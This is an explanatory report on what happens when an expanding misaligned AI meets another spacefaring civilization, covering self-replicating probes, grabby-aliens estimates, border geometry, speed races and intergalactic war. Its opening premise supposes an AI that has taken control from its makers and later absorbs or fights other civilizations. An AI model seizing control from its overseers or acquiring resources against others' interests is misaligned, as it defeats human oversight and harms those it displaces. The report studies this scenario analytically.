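# What happens when an expanding misaligned AI meets another expanding civilization

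## The encounter and its possible outcomes

A misaligned AI is one that has taken control from its makers and pursues goals they would not endorse. Most discussion of such an AI stops with the loss of Earth, but an AI that could take a planet from its inhabitants could probably also leave it. If it kept settling star systems for long enough, it might reach the edge of a region that another civilization had been settling in the same way.

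Both parties would then be *expanding civilizations*, meaning societies or AIs that keep settling new star systems or galaxies and using their resources. "Civilization" here implies nothing about biology or consciousness. The party from elsewhere is called *the other civilization*, and it may itself be an AI that displaced its makers. Each party has a *frontier*, the outer edge of the region it has settled. The question is what happens once the two frontiers touch, especially to the other civilization. Nobody has observed such a meeting or either party to it. Physics establishes a few points about distances and delays, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, gives conditional results about fighting and bargaining. The rest is guesswork, though some of it is careful.

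### Why an AI would leave Earth

An AI whose goal is to make as many of some object as possible, or to compute as many digits of pi as possible, can always use more matter and energy. An AI with a goal that looks modest can also have reason to keep acquiring resources. If it cares only about keeping one machine running forever, it has a use for spare parts, fuel after the Sun dies, and a wide buffer between the machine and anything that might disturb it. Philosophers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) applies similar reasoning to biological species, arguing that almost any motive, even a wish to talk to other life, would lead a capable species to launch at least one self-copying probe.

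This argument from motives remains a guess, because nobody knows what goals a misaligned AI would have. One whose goals concerned only Earth, or only the next thousand years, might stay at home. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, point to selection instead. They note that in Earth's history, species, cultures and organizations have tended to move into empty territory when they could. Where the territory helped them reproduce, selection favoured the behaviour that took them there, whatever individuals wanted. Something similar could happen to an AI that sends out many copies of itself. Unless it can bind every copy to stop, the few that keep going end up with nearly all the territory. This report needs only the weaker claim that some misaligned AIs expand, since one that stays at home never reaches another civilization's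 frontier.

### Probes, and the limit that light sets

The usual vehicle in this literature is the von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how a machine could build copies of itself. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, "an unmanned self-replicating spacecraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, capable of interstellar travel". The probe arrives at a star, mines whatever rock and metal it finds, and builds a factory that makes more probes, which leave for other stars. The sender has to build only the first generation. If every probe makes two successors, the 37th generation alone outnumbers the roughly hundred billion stars of the Milky Way. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) collects estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for filling a galaxy, which is short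 compared with the universe's age of 13.8 billion years. The gaps between galaxies are much wider, but Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, cited in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), argue that probes could cross those too.

*Fermi and Lotka* argues that probes would face hazards just as organisms do, so their numbers would grow far more slowly than pure doubling suggests. The objection is fair, but as the paper concedes, it does not rule out expansion. A lineage can survive heavy losses as long as each probe leaves, on average, more than one working successor.

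The firmest constraint on this scenario is that no ship or signal can travel faster than light. Suppose two civilizations start expanding at the same moment, a billion light-years apart, and each advances at 80% of lightspeed. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, their frontiers meet after 625 million years. The leading probes on each side first see the other civilization about 70 million years before that. The first light from the other civilization takes a billion years to reach each home planet, so it arrives 375 million years after the frontiers meet. If a probe at the point of contact sends a request home for instructions, the answer arrives another billion years later. An expanding civilization's probes must therefore carry any policy towards other civilizations with them from the start.

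Cosmic expansion adds a second limit. Space is stretching at a growing rate, which carries distant galaxies away faster than any ship can follow. Each civilization therefore has a *reachable universe*, the set of galaxies its probes could ever reach, and the later it sets out, the smaller this set is. Cosmic expansion need not slow the frontier, which Hanson and colleagues compare to an aircraft under power rather than a thrown ball. The probes stop, develop local resources and launch again, so the frontier keeps a steady pace relative to the galaxies around it.

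### How likely a meeting is

The best-known estimate comes from the same paper by Hanson and colleagues, and it starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. Evolution on Earth may have needed several *hard steps*, developments so improbable that each would typically take far longer than the lifetime of a planet. The origin of life is a common candidate. If a planet needs *n* such steps to produce a technological species, its chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will burn about two thousand times longer than the Sun, so nearly all technological species should arise around them in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there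 are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years.

Their explanation is a deadline. If expanding civilizations (they call them "grabby") fill the universe soon, species like humanity can arise only before that happens, and an early date stops being surprising. The model has three parameters:

- The power *n*, which they take from the timing of events in Earth's history. Hard steps that all succeed in time should be spread roughly evenly over the window available. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and about 1.1 billion years of habitability for complex life remain. Those two gaps, in a window of 5.4 billion years, suggest about 12 steps and about 4. Corrections for galaxies and for cosmic expansion push the figure around further, and the authors settle on 6 as a cautious middle value, with 3 to 12 as plausible.
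- The rate at which grabby civilizations arise. They fix it by treating the present date as a typical one for such a civilization to be born.
- The speed of expansion. Slow frontiers would let light run far ahead of them, and astronomers would see huge altered regions in the sky. They see none. With fast frontiers this is what one should expect, since a civilization near enough to be visible would mostly have arrived already. The authors conclude that frontiers move at more than half the speed of light.

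The resulting estimate is that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the volume of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Given the paper's figure for the density of galaxies, territories of that size would put neighbours about 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years apart on average. In a simulation with expansion at half lightspeed and *n* = 6, a quarter of civilizations meet a neighbour within 490 million years of their birth, and three quarters within 2.2 billion.

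The main objection is to the premise. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps at all. On their account, complex life evolved fairly quickly once Earth's surface became fit for it, so humans arrived neither early nor late. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, addresses the puzzle of humans' apparent earliness differently, arguing that if small, long-lived red stars cannot host observers, most of the supposed later arrivals would never exist. Hanson and colleagues reply to arguments of this second kind that only a very strict limit on habitable stars would remove the puzzle, and that such a limit assumes life can only follow a path like Earth's. If either objection holds, the case for a crowded universe loses its main support, though this would not show that the universe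 is empty.

A newer model, from *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026), has no hard steps. It assumes that every galaxy has the same small, constant chance λ per billion years of launching self-spreading probes, and that each launch grows as a sphere at a fixed speed. The fraction of the universe filled by today is *f* = 1 − e^(−*k*λ), where *k* depends on the speed and on how early the first launch could happen. If the earliest launches come 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one galaxy in a million launching probes at a tenth of lightspeed is enough to fill half the universe by today, as is one in a billion at close to lightspeed. The model estimates how thinly spread expanding civilizations could be and still run into one another, but not whether any exist.

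The disagreement over how much of the universe is already full is largely a philosophical one about whether humanity's existence is evidence that life is common. The *self-indication assumption* holds that it is. One should reason as if one were a random draw from all possible observers, so a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers like oneself that it contains. In Kipping's model, that number is proportional to λ, because more launches go with more civilizations, multiplied by e^(−*k*λ), the share of space still free for them to arise in. The product peaks at *k*λ = 1, where about 63% of the universe is already full. The *self-sampling assumption* instead draws only from observers who actually exist. On that view, Kipping notes, humanity's presence in an unfilled region gives little reason to prefer any value of *f*, the filled fraction, provided some observers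 exist either way.

Lukas Finnveden made a fuller calculation using the self-indication assumption in 2019. He started from broad uncertainty about how often planets produce intergalactic civilizations and ruled out rates at which one would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way by now. He then weighted the remaining rates by how many civilizations like ours each implies, and simulated the spread at 80% of lightspeed. On these assumptions, a meeting is close to certain, because other civilizations have on average already settled 95% of humanity's reachable universe by the time probes from Earth arrive. They would eventually have reached about two thirds of the remaining 5% too.

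Without that assumption, the answer can reverse. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, whose treatment of the uncertainties Finnveden largely adopted, finds a large probability that there is little or no alien life, because estimates of how often life begins are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper, thinks it more likely than not that humanity is alone in the part of the universe it can affect, according to a reply quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. He still calls the alternative quite plausible.

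Nate Soares, a researcher on AI alignment, guesses that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away, and that those with a head start of a billion years are probably more than a billion light-years away. Physics gives some support to the second figure, because fast-expanding aliens with that head start would already have reached us if they were nearer. The first figure lacks that support but is consistent with the spacing in the Hanson model. Nobody in this literature expects a meeting soon on a human timescale.

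### Four ways it can end

None of these models describes the meeting itself. Hanson and colleagues say only that civilizations in contact might fight or might keep peaceful borders. Their diagrams show each civilization keeping what it has, but only because the diagrams need some rule. Ord says that many dynamics are possible and that it is unclear which model is best. The proposals fit reasonably well into four outcomes.

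In a *stable border*, each side keeps what it held and neither tries seriously to take more. If the two frontiers met in a sparse region between galaxy clusters, for example, each side would fortify the last systems it reached, watch the other, and go on using its stars much as it would have alone. The border's location depends mostly on who set out first and how fast each side travels, and whether it holds depends on how much of an advantage defence has over attack.

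*War* means that at least one side tries to take territory by force and the other resists. For example, the AI's probes might invade a galaxy that the other civilization settled ten million years earlier. They take it star by star, while the defenders destroy whatever they cannot hold. After a million years, the AI controls the galaxy, but much of the usable energy there is gone.

The third outcome is a *negotiated division or merger*. In a division, the parties agree on a border and perhaps on some trade across it. In a merger, they jointly build a successor that gives weight to both parties' goals, in proportion to what each could have won by fighting, and hand their territory over to it. For example, if the AI wants to fill space with some manufactured object and the other civilization wants to fill it with music, the successor would value both. Jim Buhler, also quoted in *Longtermist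 implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, calls this kind of cooperation "values handshakes" and contrasts it with conflict.

Another possible outcome is *absorption*, in which the weaker side loses control of its territory with little or no fighting. For example, the other civilization might have begun expanding only a few million years before contact and hold a handful of galaxies, while the AI holds a million. The AI would take over those few galaxies and rebuild them for its own purposes. It may leave the former owners a single star system, a stored record of their civilization, or nothing.

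These outcomes can follow one another. A war may end in a border once both sides are exhausted, and one side may later absorb the other if its technology pulls ahead. An agreed division can break down into war. Different outcomes can also occur at the same time in different places. The frontier between civilizations of this size could run for hundreds of millions of light-years, and a message would take at least that many years to travel from one end to the other. One stretch might therefore be at war while another has a long-standing treaty.

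### Counting what the other civilization keeps

To compare such endings one needs a common measure. *Retained value* is what the other civilization still achieves by its own standards, as a fraction of what the territory it held at contact would have yielded in undisturbed peace. In symbols:

*R* = 1 − *w* − *d* + *g*

Here *w* is the share of value lost to force or the threat of it, whether galaxies are destroyed in the fighting or taken over by the other side. *d* is the share that goes to defence instead of what the civilization cares about, and *g* is what it gains from trade. In an invented example, a civilization that loses 10% of its value in an early war, then uses 2% to guard the border and gains 1% from trade, ends with *R* = 0.89. With the same share going to defence, no trade and no losses to force, *R* is 0.98. If the civilization is absorbed, *R* is near zero, plus whatever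 the stronger side chooses to leave it.

*R* can exceed 1 if trade brings in more than defence uses up. It can also fall below zero, but only if the victor fills the captured territory with things the losers consider worse than emptiness, out of spite or to carry out a threat.

The shares refer to value, which may not be proportional to the number of galaxies. With *linear returns*, each additional galaxy is worth as much to its owner as the last, so losing half the galaxies means losing half the value. With *diminishing returns*, each additional galaxy is worth less than the last. A civilization that mainly wants to survive and continue its own projects might then lose half its galaxies but only a few percent of the value.

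The baseline counts only territory the other civilization held at contact. It deliberately leaves out galaxies that civilization would have settled later if nothing had come from Earth. By Finnveden's figures, these make up most of what Earth's probes reach first. Their loss is real, but an AI that arrived first and then kept the peace would cause it as surely as a hostile one.

Retained value is also measured by a civilization's own standards, which humans may not share. A civilization that devotes its galaxies to some calculation may retain 98% of its value and produce nothing that a human would care about. One that breeds creatures in order to torment them may retain just as much, and a human observer would prefer a low *R* in that case. How often the two standards agree is an open question. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* uses the term Civ-Similarity Hypothesis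 for the idea that a civilization descended from humanity would produce about as much value, per unit of resources, as any other. It lists arguments for and against the hypothesis without endorsing them. For example, humans seem unusually compassionate among Earth's animals, which suggests that their descendants would produce more value than other civilizations, but humans are also likely to be biased when they judge themselves.

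## How much space each side holds when the frontiers meet

In the simplest model of a meeting, the two sides neither fight nor bargain. Each galaxy belongs to whichever side reaches it first, and probes that find a galaxy occupied move on to other targets. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), the physicist S. Jay Olson worked out the border that forms under this rule. No one knows whether real civilizations would follow it, but the model shows what each side would hold before anyone fights, trades or gives way.

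Olson assumes that the first civilization to reach a galaxy takes all of it, because self-copying probes should fill a galaxy in less time than they need to fly to the next one. A latecomer would rarely find a galaxy half settled, so the border between the two civilizations should be thin. Olson also tested whether a frontier that hops from galaxy to galaxy spreads as a smooth sphere. In a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with no hop longer than 60 million light-years, the shortest chain of hops was on average only 1.1% longer than the straight-line distance.

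### A clock that keeps pace with light

At any point on the border, both sides arrive at the same moment. If side 1 starts at time *t*₁ and travels a distance *d*₁ at speed *v*₁, and likewise for side 2, then

*t*₁ + *d*₁/*v*₁ = *t*₂ + *d*₂/*v*₂

In a static universe that would be the whole derivation. In ours, space stretches while the probes are under way, so two changes of unit are needed. The first is to use *comoving distance*, which factors out the expansion, so that the distance between two far-apart galaxies stays roughly constant. The second is to use *conformal time*, which Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, defines by how far light has travelled. One conformal year is the time light needs to cover one comoving light-year. In symbols, conformal time is

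τ = ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*)

where *a*(*t*) is the size of space relative to today. A conformal year now lasts as long as an ordinary one. In the far future it will last much longer, because light will need more time to get from one galaxy to the next. A frontier that keeps to a fixed fraction of light speed always covers that same fraction of light's comoving distance, so once τ replaces *t* in the equation, the geometry of static space applies exactly.

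Ord calculates that light leaving today can never cover more than 16.5 billion comoving light-years, so the infinite future contains only 16.5 billion conformal years. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calls this a travel distance budget. (Olson's figures, 16.6 and 16.7 billion, differ slightly because they rest on different cosmological measurements.) A frontier that leaves today at half the speed of light can get only a little over 8 billion comoving light-years out, however long it keeps going.

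A frontier holds its speed only if its probes repeatedly stop and relaunch. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) reports a calculation by Stuart Armstrong for probes launched at half the speed of light. A probe that coasts all the way can reach about 4 billion light-years, while one that stops every billion years to relaunch at full speed can reach 7.5 billion.

### Same speed, different starting dates

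If both sides travel at the same speed *v*, the condition becomes *d*₁ − *d*₂ = *v*(τ₂ − τ₁). If neither side has a head start, the border is a flat plane halfway between the two homes. Otherwise, every point on the border is farther from the earlier starter's home than from the later starter's by the same amount, and the border is one sheet of a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the later starter's home.

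Suppose a misaligned AI leaves Earth today at half the speed of light, and another civilization left its home a billion light-years away at the same speed 500 million years ago. *The Search for Technosignatures (2026)*, a review, gives distances of that order for such civilizations. When the AI launches, the other frontier has already covered 250 million light-years. Each side then crosses half of the remaining 750 million light-years, and they meet after 750 million years. On the line between the two homes, the AI holds 375 million light-years and the other civilization holds 625 million. In general, if both sides expand at speed *v* from homes a distance *D* apart, and one has a head start of time *h*, the later side gets (*D* − *vh*)/2.

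That line understates how unequal the two sides are when they first touch. Each is still a complete sphere, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the earlier side holds 4.6 times as much space. The gap narrows later because both frontiers keep advancing in every other direction while the zone of contact spreads outward as a ring. Under Olson's volume formula, the AI holds 36% of the combined territory by the end of conformal time.

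Even without a neighbour, a civilization that waits 100 million years before setting out loses about 2% of its reachable universe, according to Ord. If it has a neighbour a billion light-years away that did not wait, and both travel at half the speed of light, the loss is about 6%. If the neighbour starts only 5 million years sooner, the midpoint of the border moves by 1.25 million light-years and the later side loses 0.2% of its eventual territory. Ord estimates that light from Earth can reach 20 billion galaxies, and at that density the 0.2% is about 3 million galaxies.

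### Different speeds

If both sides start at the same time, one expanding at 0.9 of light speed and the other at 0.6, the slower side holds 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6), or 40%, of the line between their homes. The two sides reach a point at the same time if it is 1.5 times as far from the faster side's home as from the slower side's. These points form a sphere that encloses the slower side's home.

The sphere is correct only on the side that faces the faster civilization. Straight paths from the faster civilization to the region behind the slower one's home run through occupied galaxies, so the faster probes have to go around and arrive later than the equation assumes. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, found the same problem in a model with many civilizations. The standard formula for expanding bubbles lets fast domains pass through slow ones and emerge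 on the other side, so it overestimates how much space the fast ones hold.

For two parties the exact answer comes from the mathematics of crystal growth. Schaudt (1991), in *Multiplicatively Weighted Crystal Growth Voronoi Diagrams*, described how a fast-growing crystal wraps around a slow one, and Kobayashi and Sugihara, in *Crystal Voronoi Diagram and Its Applications*, derived the border. Let *a* be the distance between the homes, *k* the ratio of the speeds, and θ the angle at the slower side's home, measured from the direction of the faster one. The border follows the sphere until θ reaches 90 degrees. From there to 180 degrees it is a logarithmic spiral, whose distance from the slower side's home is

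*r*(θ) = *a*/√(*k*² − 1) · exp[(θ − π/2)/√(*k*² − 1)]

with θ in radians. Kobayashi and Sugihara worked in a plane, but by symmetry one can rotate their curve about the line between the homes. With homes a billion light-years apart and speeds of 0.9 and 0.6, the slower side's territory extends 3.65 billion light-years behind its home, where the simple sphere would give 2 billion. The detour leaves it about 70% more volume than the sphere would.

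Even so, the two arms of the faster frontier meet behind the slower side after about 6 billion conformal years and enclose it. If the homes were more than about 2.75 billion light-years apart, conformal time would run out before the arms met, and the slower side would keep an open route.

The table applies these formulas to two homes a billion light-years apart. In each row, the disadvantaged side starts today. The last column gives that side's eventual territory as a share of what it would have reached with no neighbour.

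| Disadvantaged side | Neighbour | Share of the line between homes | Share of the territory it would have reached alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 of light speed | same speed, same start | 50% | 54.5% |
| 0.50 | same speed, 5 million years earlier | 49.9% | 54.4% |
| 0.50 | same speed, 500 million years earlier | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.51, same start | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.90, same start | 40% | 0.3% |

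The last row is the striking one. A side that holds 40% of the line ends up with almost nothing of what it could have had, because a head start is a fixed quantity while a speed advantage keeps growing with distance. Even one percentage point of speed costs the slower side as much eventual territory as a head start of about 250 million years would. (Most of that loss is territory the slower side never held, so it does not lower retained value.)

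The split therefore depends heavily on how similar the speeds are. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, argues that mature civilizations should all travel at nearly the same speed. Going faster becomes steeply harder within a narrow range of speeds and impossible somewhere below the speed of light, so every advanced civilization should soon reach the same practical limit. The rising difficulty follows from physics, but it is a guess that all civilizations would end up within a percentage point of each other. In the example above, even a tenth of a point is worth about 25 million years of head start. If starting dates typically differ by hundreds of millions of years, they would matter more than speed only if speeds agreed to within about a point.

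Stopping to build new probes also lowers a civilization's average speed. If each hop covers 60 million light-years at 0.8 of light speed, the flight takes 75 million years, and a stop of one million years lowers the average to 0.79. A delay matters less if it does not hold up the next launch. In his 2014 model, Olson compared civilizations that travel at 0.50 of light speed and settle a region 10 million years after the first probes pass with civilizations that travel at 0.52 but take 100 million years to settle. The faster strategy wins more space for a civilization that starts early, but the slower one does better for a latecomer because its neighbours leave it too little room to make up the longer delay.

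### Trapped between neighbours

When civilizations expand at equal speeds, two neighbours can enclose another civilization, but a single neighbour cannot, because the border between them is a hyperboloid, which does not close. Olson calls a civilization *trapped* if it runs into other civilizations' borders in every direction before it reaches the limit set by cosmic expansion.

Olson works out the case of a young civilization that sees two others begin expanding, each 3 billion light-years away. Their light took 3 billion conformal years to arrive, so they have a head start of that length. If the two lie 90 degrees apart in the sky, the young civilization is trapped once the speed all three share exceeds 0.758 of light speed. If they lie in opposite directions, the threshold falls to about 0.29.

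Faster propulsion can hurt a latecomer even when everyone has it. At high speed, an older civilization's frontier follows close behind the first light that reveals it, so by the time the latecomer's astronomers notice anything, the older civilization has taken most of the space in between. With one visible neighbour, the latecomer does best if the top speed for both sides is around 0.75 of light speed. By Olson's formula, at 0.99 it gets less than a tenth as much territory as at 0.75. The latecomer's final volume differs by a factor of only about two between a neighbour just outside the home supercluster and one 8 billion light-years away.

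Olson describes these as best cases, since there may be more neighbours whose light has yet to arrive. In a universe as crowded as the one Hanson and colleagues infer, nearly everyone would be trapped, and an early start would matter far more than in the two-party examples. In one scenario from Olson's 2014 model, expanding civilizations already hold 88% of space, and a very early starter can expect several hundred times the volume of one that starts today.

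### What it is worth paying for speed

If a speed advantage is worth so much, a civilization might burn a large part of its resources to get one. Sandberg asks how much would be rational. Suppose it can turn matter into energy perfectly, builds probes from a fraction *f* of its available mass, and uses the rest to launch them. Setting the kinetic energy of the probes equal to the energy available gives a top speed of

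*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

If half the available mass goes into probes and the rest into fuel, the probes leave at 0.87 of light speed. If only a tenth goes into probes, they leave at 0.995, but there are a fifth as many. Braking takes more fuel. To stop at its destination, even an ideal rocket needs a launch mass 3.7 times its payload for a trip at 0.87 of light speed, and nearly 20 times at 0.995. Dust and radiation also limit speed, and beyond some speed extra fuel makes the probes almost no faster.

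Sandberg finds that the total energy needed is still tiny compared with the resources within reach. The mass-energy of a single solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 0.96 of light speed. A civilization that needs more fuel can settle its surroundings first. In one of his examples, a group with most of its solar system's resources crosses 200 light-years at 0.83 of light speed in 240 years. A rival with fewer resources, limited to 0.55 of light speed, would take 361 years, but it arrives in 214 years if it first collects resources from nearby stars and then travels faster.

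Waiting for better engines can pay too. A delay *d* is worthwhile for a target at distance *L* if

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*

where *v*₁ is the speed available now and *v*₂ the speed available later. If the contested region lies 500 million light-years out, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.81 of light speed is worth a wait of up to 7.7 million years. An AI therefore has little reason to rush its first launch by a century at the expense of its design, at least as far as distant neighbours are concerned.

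If two rival factions leave Earth together, the faster one reaches every target first and can take everything. Olson calculates in *Capturing the cosmos* that at about half the speed of light, an extra 1% of light speed gives a lead of 100,000 years at the nearest large galaxy, which may be long enough to settle all of it. Between civilizations with separate homes, the same advantage only moves the border. The pressure to race is therefore strongest between factions of one civilization, before it has met another.

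If two civilizations that started expanding at the same time both speed up from 0.8 to 0.9 of light speed, the border between them stays where it was, so the effort of going faster wins neither side territory from the other. Each can still reach 12.5% farther before cosmic expansion stops it, which gives it 42% more volume in directions where nobody is in the way. If one side started earlier, the same increase in speed moves the border toward the other side.

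Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that competition among settlers would drive them to burn more and more of the resources they found in order to keep moving. Sandberg replies that Hanson's settlers move in short hops, which gives this pressure many generations to act on, while long-range probes go through only a few. His reply is convincing for an AI that keeps its probes to a single plan, but much weaker for one whose copies compete with each other.

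Sandberg also considers cases where racing uses up a lot of resources. Once both sides have reached the speed limit, they can only improve their chances of winning a particular galaxy by sending more probes, or riskier ones. He compares these probes to lottery tickets, which can absorb any amount of resources. Calling off such a contest would be difficult, because most of the participants could not hear from home in time, if at all. Olson calculates that if a civilization expands faster than about 0.26 of light speed, more than half of its final volume can never send a signal back to the home galaxy. Sandberg concludes that bad ground rules could lead to enormous waste if they are in place when contact is lost. He puts the possible loss from using resources too early at a factor of 10³⁰, but this applies to a civilization that wants something like computation, which takes less energy as the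 universe cools. The loss would matter little to a civilization that wants its results soon.

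## The view that contact ends in a stable border

In Olson's model, probes that find a galaxy occupied move on. They would have a reason to do so if war over settled galaxies were *defence-dominant*, meaning that taking territory requires far more resources than holding it. The border would then stay roughly where the frontiers met. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes the fullest case for this view in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), while warning readers that the essay is not a physicist's work. Rob Wiblin presented the argument in 2026 for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours and concluded that the universe probably settles into a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever reached it first.

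### Two equal galaxies at war

Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy has a *galaxy-wide civilization*, one that can use most of its galaxy's energy and matter. The two civilizations are about equally strong, and neither has any useful technology left to invent. The distance between them is short for galaxies, which favours the attacker.

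The first weapon is the laser. Both sides surround their stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that catch most of a star's output and can also power lasers. In Millidge's scenario, the attacker's lasers converge on one spot with about 10³⁵ watts, around 1% of the light output of a large galaxy. The beam loses almost no power on the way because the space between galaxies is nearly empty. The target gets no warning, since no signal can overtake the beam.

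Blowing an Earth apart takes about 10³² joules. Millidge says the beam would do this in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says a few microseconds, but 10³² joules at 10³⁵ watts takes a thousandth of a second. Nothing in the argument depends on the difference. Millidge also makes the laser too small. Light of wavelength λ from an aperture of width *D* spreads, over a distance *L*, into a spot with a radius of about

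1.22 λ*L*/*D*

Focusing infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre onto a spot 300 kilometres wide at Andromeda's distance requires an aperture of about 0.6 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, far more than the thousands of kilometres Millidge mentions. A Dyson sphere can easily be wide enough for this larger aperture, so the correction doesn't rule out the weapon.

Two other analyses make the opposite error. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) calculates a spot a thousand times too wide, so its conclusion that beams are useless between galaxies does not hold. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, gives a required aperture roughly a thousand times larger than the formula does.

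The main limit on beams is *light delay*, the time a signal needs to cross the distance between two parties. The attacker sees the other galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there, so the attacker's information is 5 million years out of date when the beam arrives. The beam would probably still hit stars and planets, because they move so regularly. A habitat with engines is much safer because it can change course. If it changed its velocity by 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, just after giving off the light the attacker used to aim, it could be anywhere in a disc a light-year across when the beam arrives. If the attacker widened a 10³⁵-watt beam to cover the whole disc, the beam would be about as intense as ordinary sunlight.

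To hit a target like that, the attacker needs a weapon that can steer. Millidge's second weapon is the relativistic kill vehicle, a solid projectile that hits its target at close to the speed of light. At 90% of light speed, each kilogram carries the energy of 28 megatons of TNT. The projectile can survey the enemy galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, choose a target and correct its course until it hits.

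A projectile launched from Andromeda at 0.9 of light speed arrives about 280,000 years after the light of its launch (Millidge rounds this to 250,000), so the defender has that much warning if it sees the launch. The attacker might hide the launch among its other industry, but a fast object is conspicuous in flight. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (2020) examines how gas heats the surface of a fast spacecraft, and how large and fast the craft must be for a sensitive telescope to detect the glow. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, calculate that such an object would also scatter the faint microwaves that fill space, producing a characteristic signature. Both effects follow from physics, but it is a guess that a defender could watch a whole galaxy's surroundings closely enough to use them. Millidge describes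 a defender with sensor outposts far into intergalactic space and clouds of dust laid across the likely approaches.

A defender that has seen a projectile can deflect it instead of destroying it. Space is so empty that a small sideways push, combined with damage to the projectile's sensors and engines, makes it miss everything. One objection in the anonymous critique is that deflecting a million-tonne projectile takes about 10²⁰ joules, but that is a millionth of the 10²⁶ joules the projectile carries at 0.9 of light speed.

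The critique overestimates how long the defender has to push the projectile. It allows 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile needs to cross the last light-hour. But a defender at the target sees the projectile at that distance only an hour later, when it has already covered nine tenths of the way. After the defensive laser's own travel time, about 200 seconds remain. The push must then be some twenty times harder, but it still takes only about a fifty-thousandth of the projectile's energy.

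The third weapon is an invasion fleet, which Millidge thinks is unworkable because it has to stop at its destination. A rocket slows down by firing its exhaust towards the place it is going, so the defenders would see the fleet coming for thousands of years, and it would lose the advantage of surprise. It also has to carry the braking fuel all the way. The critique points out that a magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against thin gas, needs no fuel. Millidge answers that the drag also produces radiation. The ships that survive the approach face an opponent with all its industry at hand, while their own supplies are millions of years away.

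A competent attacker would use the weapons together. It would map the other galaxy for millions of years, launch projectiles first and beams later so that everything arrived at once, and keep sending more. It would have to do this without knowing whether the attack was working, because the first news of the results would take millions of years to come back.

### How the defender lives, and what that costs

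All of this assumes that the defender has prepared. One that has not, or is much younger, could be absorbed. A prepared defender protects itself mainly by keeping nothing important in a predictable place. It extracts the hydrogen from its stars and distributes it to billions of mobile habitats. Each habitat has enough fuel for billions of years and changes its orbit at random every few thousand years. Millidge writes that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Inkstick Media's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* offers a modest present-day parallel, arguing that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in Earth orbit towards defence.

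The critique replies that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. This is correct, but the heat hardly helps an attacker aim a beam, because it shows only where the habitat was 2.5 million years ago. It is more useful for guiding a projectile that can detect it again on approach. To stop such a projectile, the defender needs its sensors and lasers, with enough spares for the network to survive a first strike. Millidge also suggests hiding behind a black hole, but the critique is right to object, because gravity bends passing light inward and focuses it behind the hole.

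The defender also needs the means to strike back. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen 2013) uses nuclear deterrence theory to ask when an interstellar attacker could expect to go unpunished. The attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid punishment by third parties. If it is 95% sure of meeting each condition, its chance of being punished is still 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. At 90%, it is 34%. These probabilities are invented, and multiplying them assumes they are independent.

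However, Korhonen was considering civilizations that might lose their home planet. He estimates from Cold War practice that a credible deterrent must threaten 1–10% of everything the attacker has. For an AI with a million galaxies, that is at least 10,000 galaxies, far more than one besieged galaxy could threaten. Retaliation can still make the attack not worthwhile, since the AI is fighting for only one galaxy. Unseen witnesses add some doubt, although Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, shows that an even chance of unknown parties acting undermines any general case for restraint as well as the case for striking first.

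If the border holds, the other civilization loses nothing to force and perhaps gains nothing from trade, so its retained value is *R* = 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share it gives up for defence. Millidge expects the active part of this defence, the sensors and lasers, to take a relatively small fraction of its resources, even under attack, but gives no number. The passive part, scattering its habitats, may take a larger share. Scattered habitats use energy less efficiently than a Dyson sphere, and messages take longer to pass between them, which slows the civilization's collective thinking. The defender has to stay scattered even in peacetime, because a beam arrives without warning.

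Having to stay spread out costs a civilization a great deal if it wants a few enormous minds, but little if it wants as many small, separate things as possible, because it would have spread out anyway.

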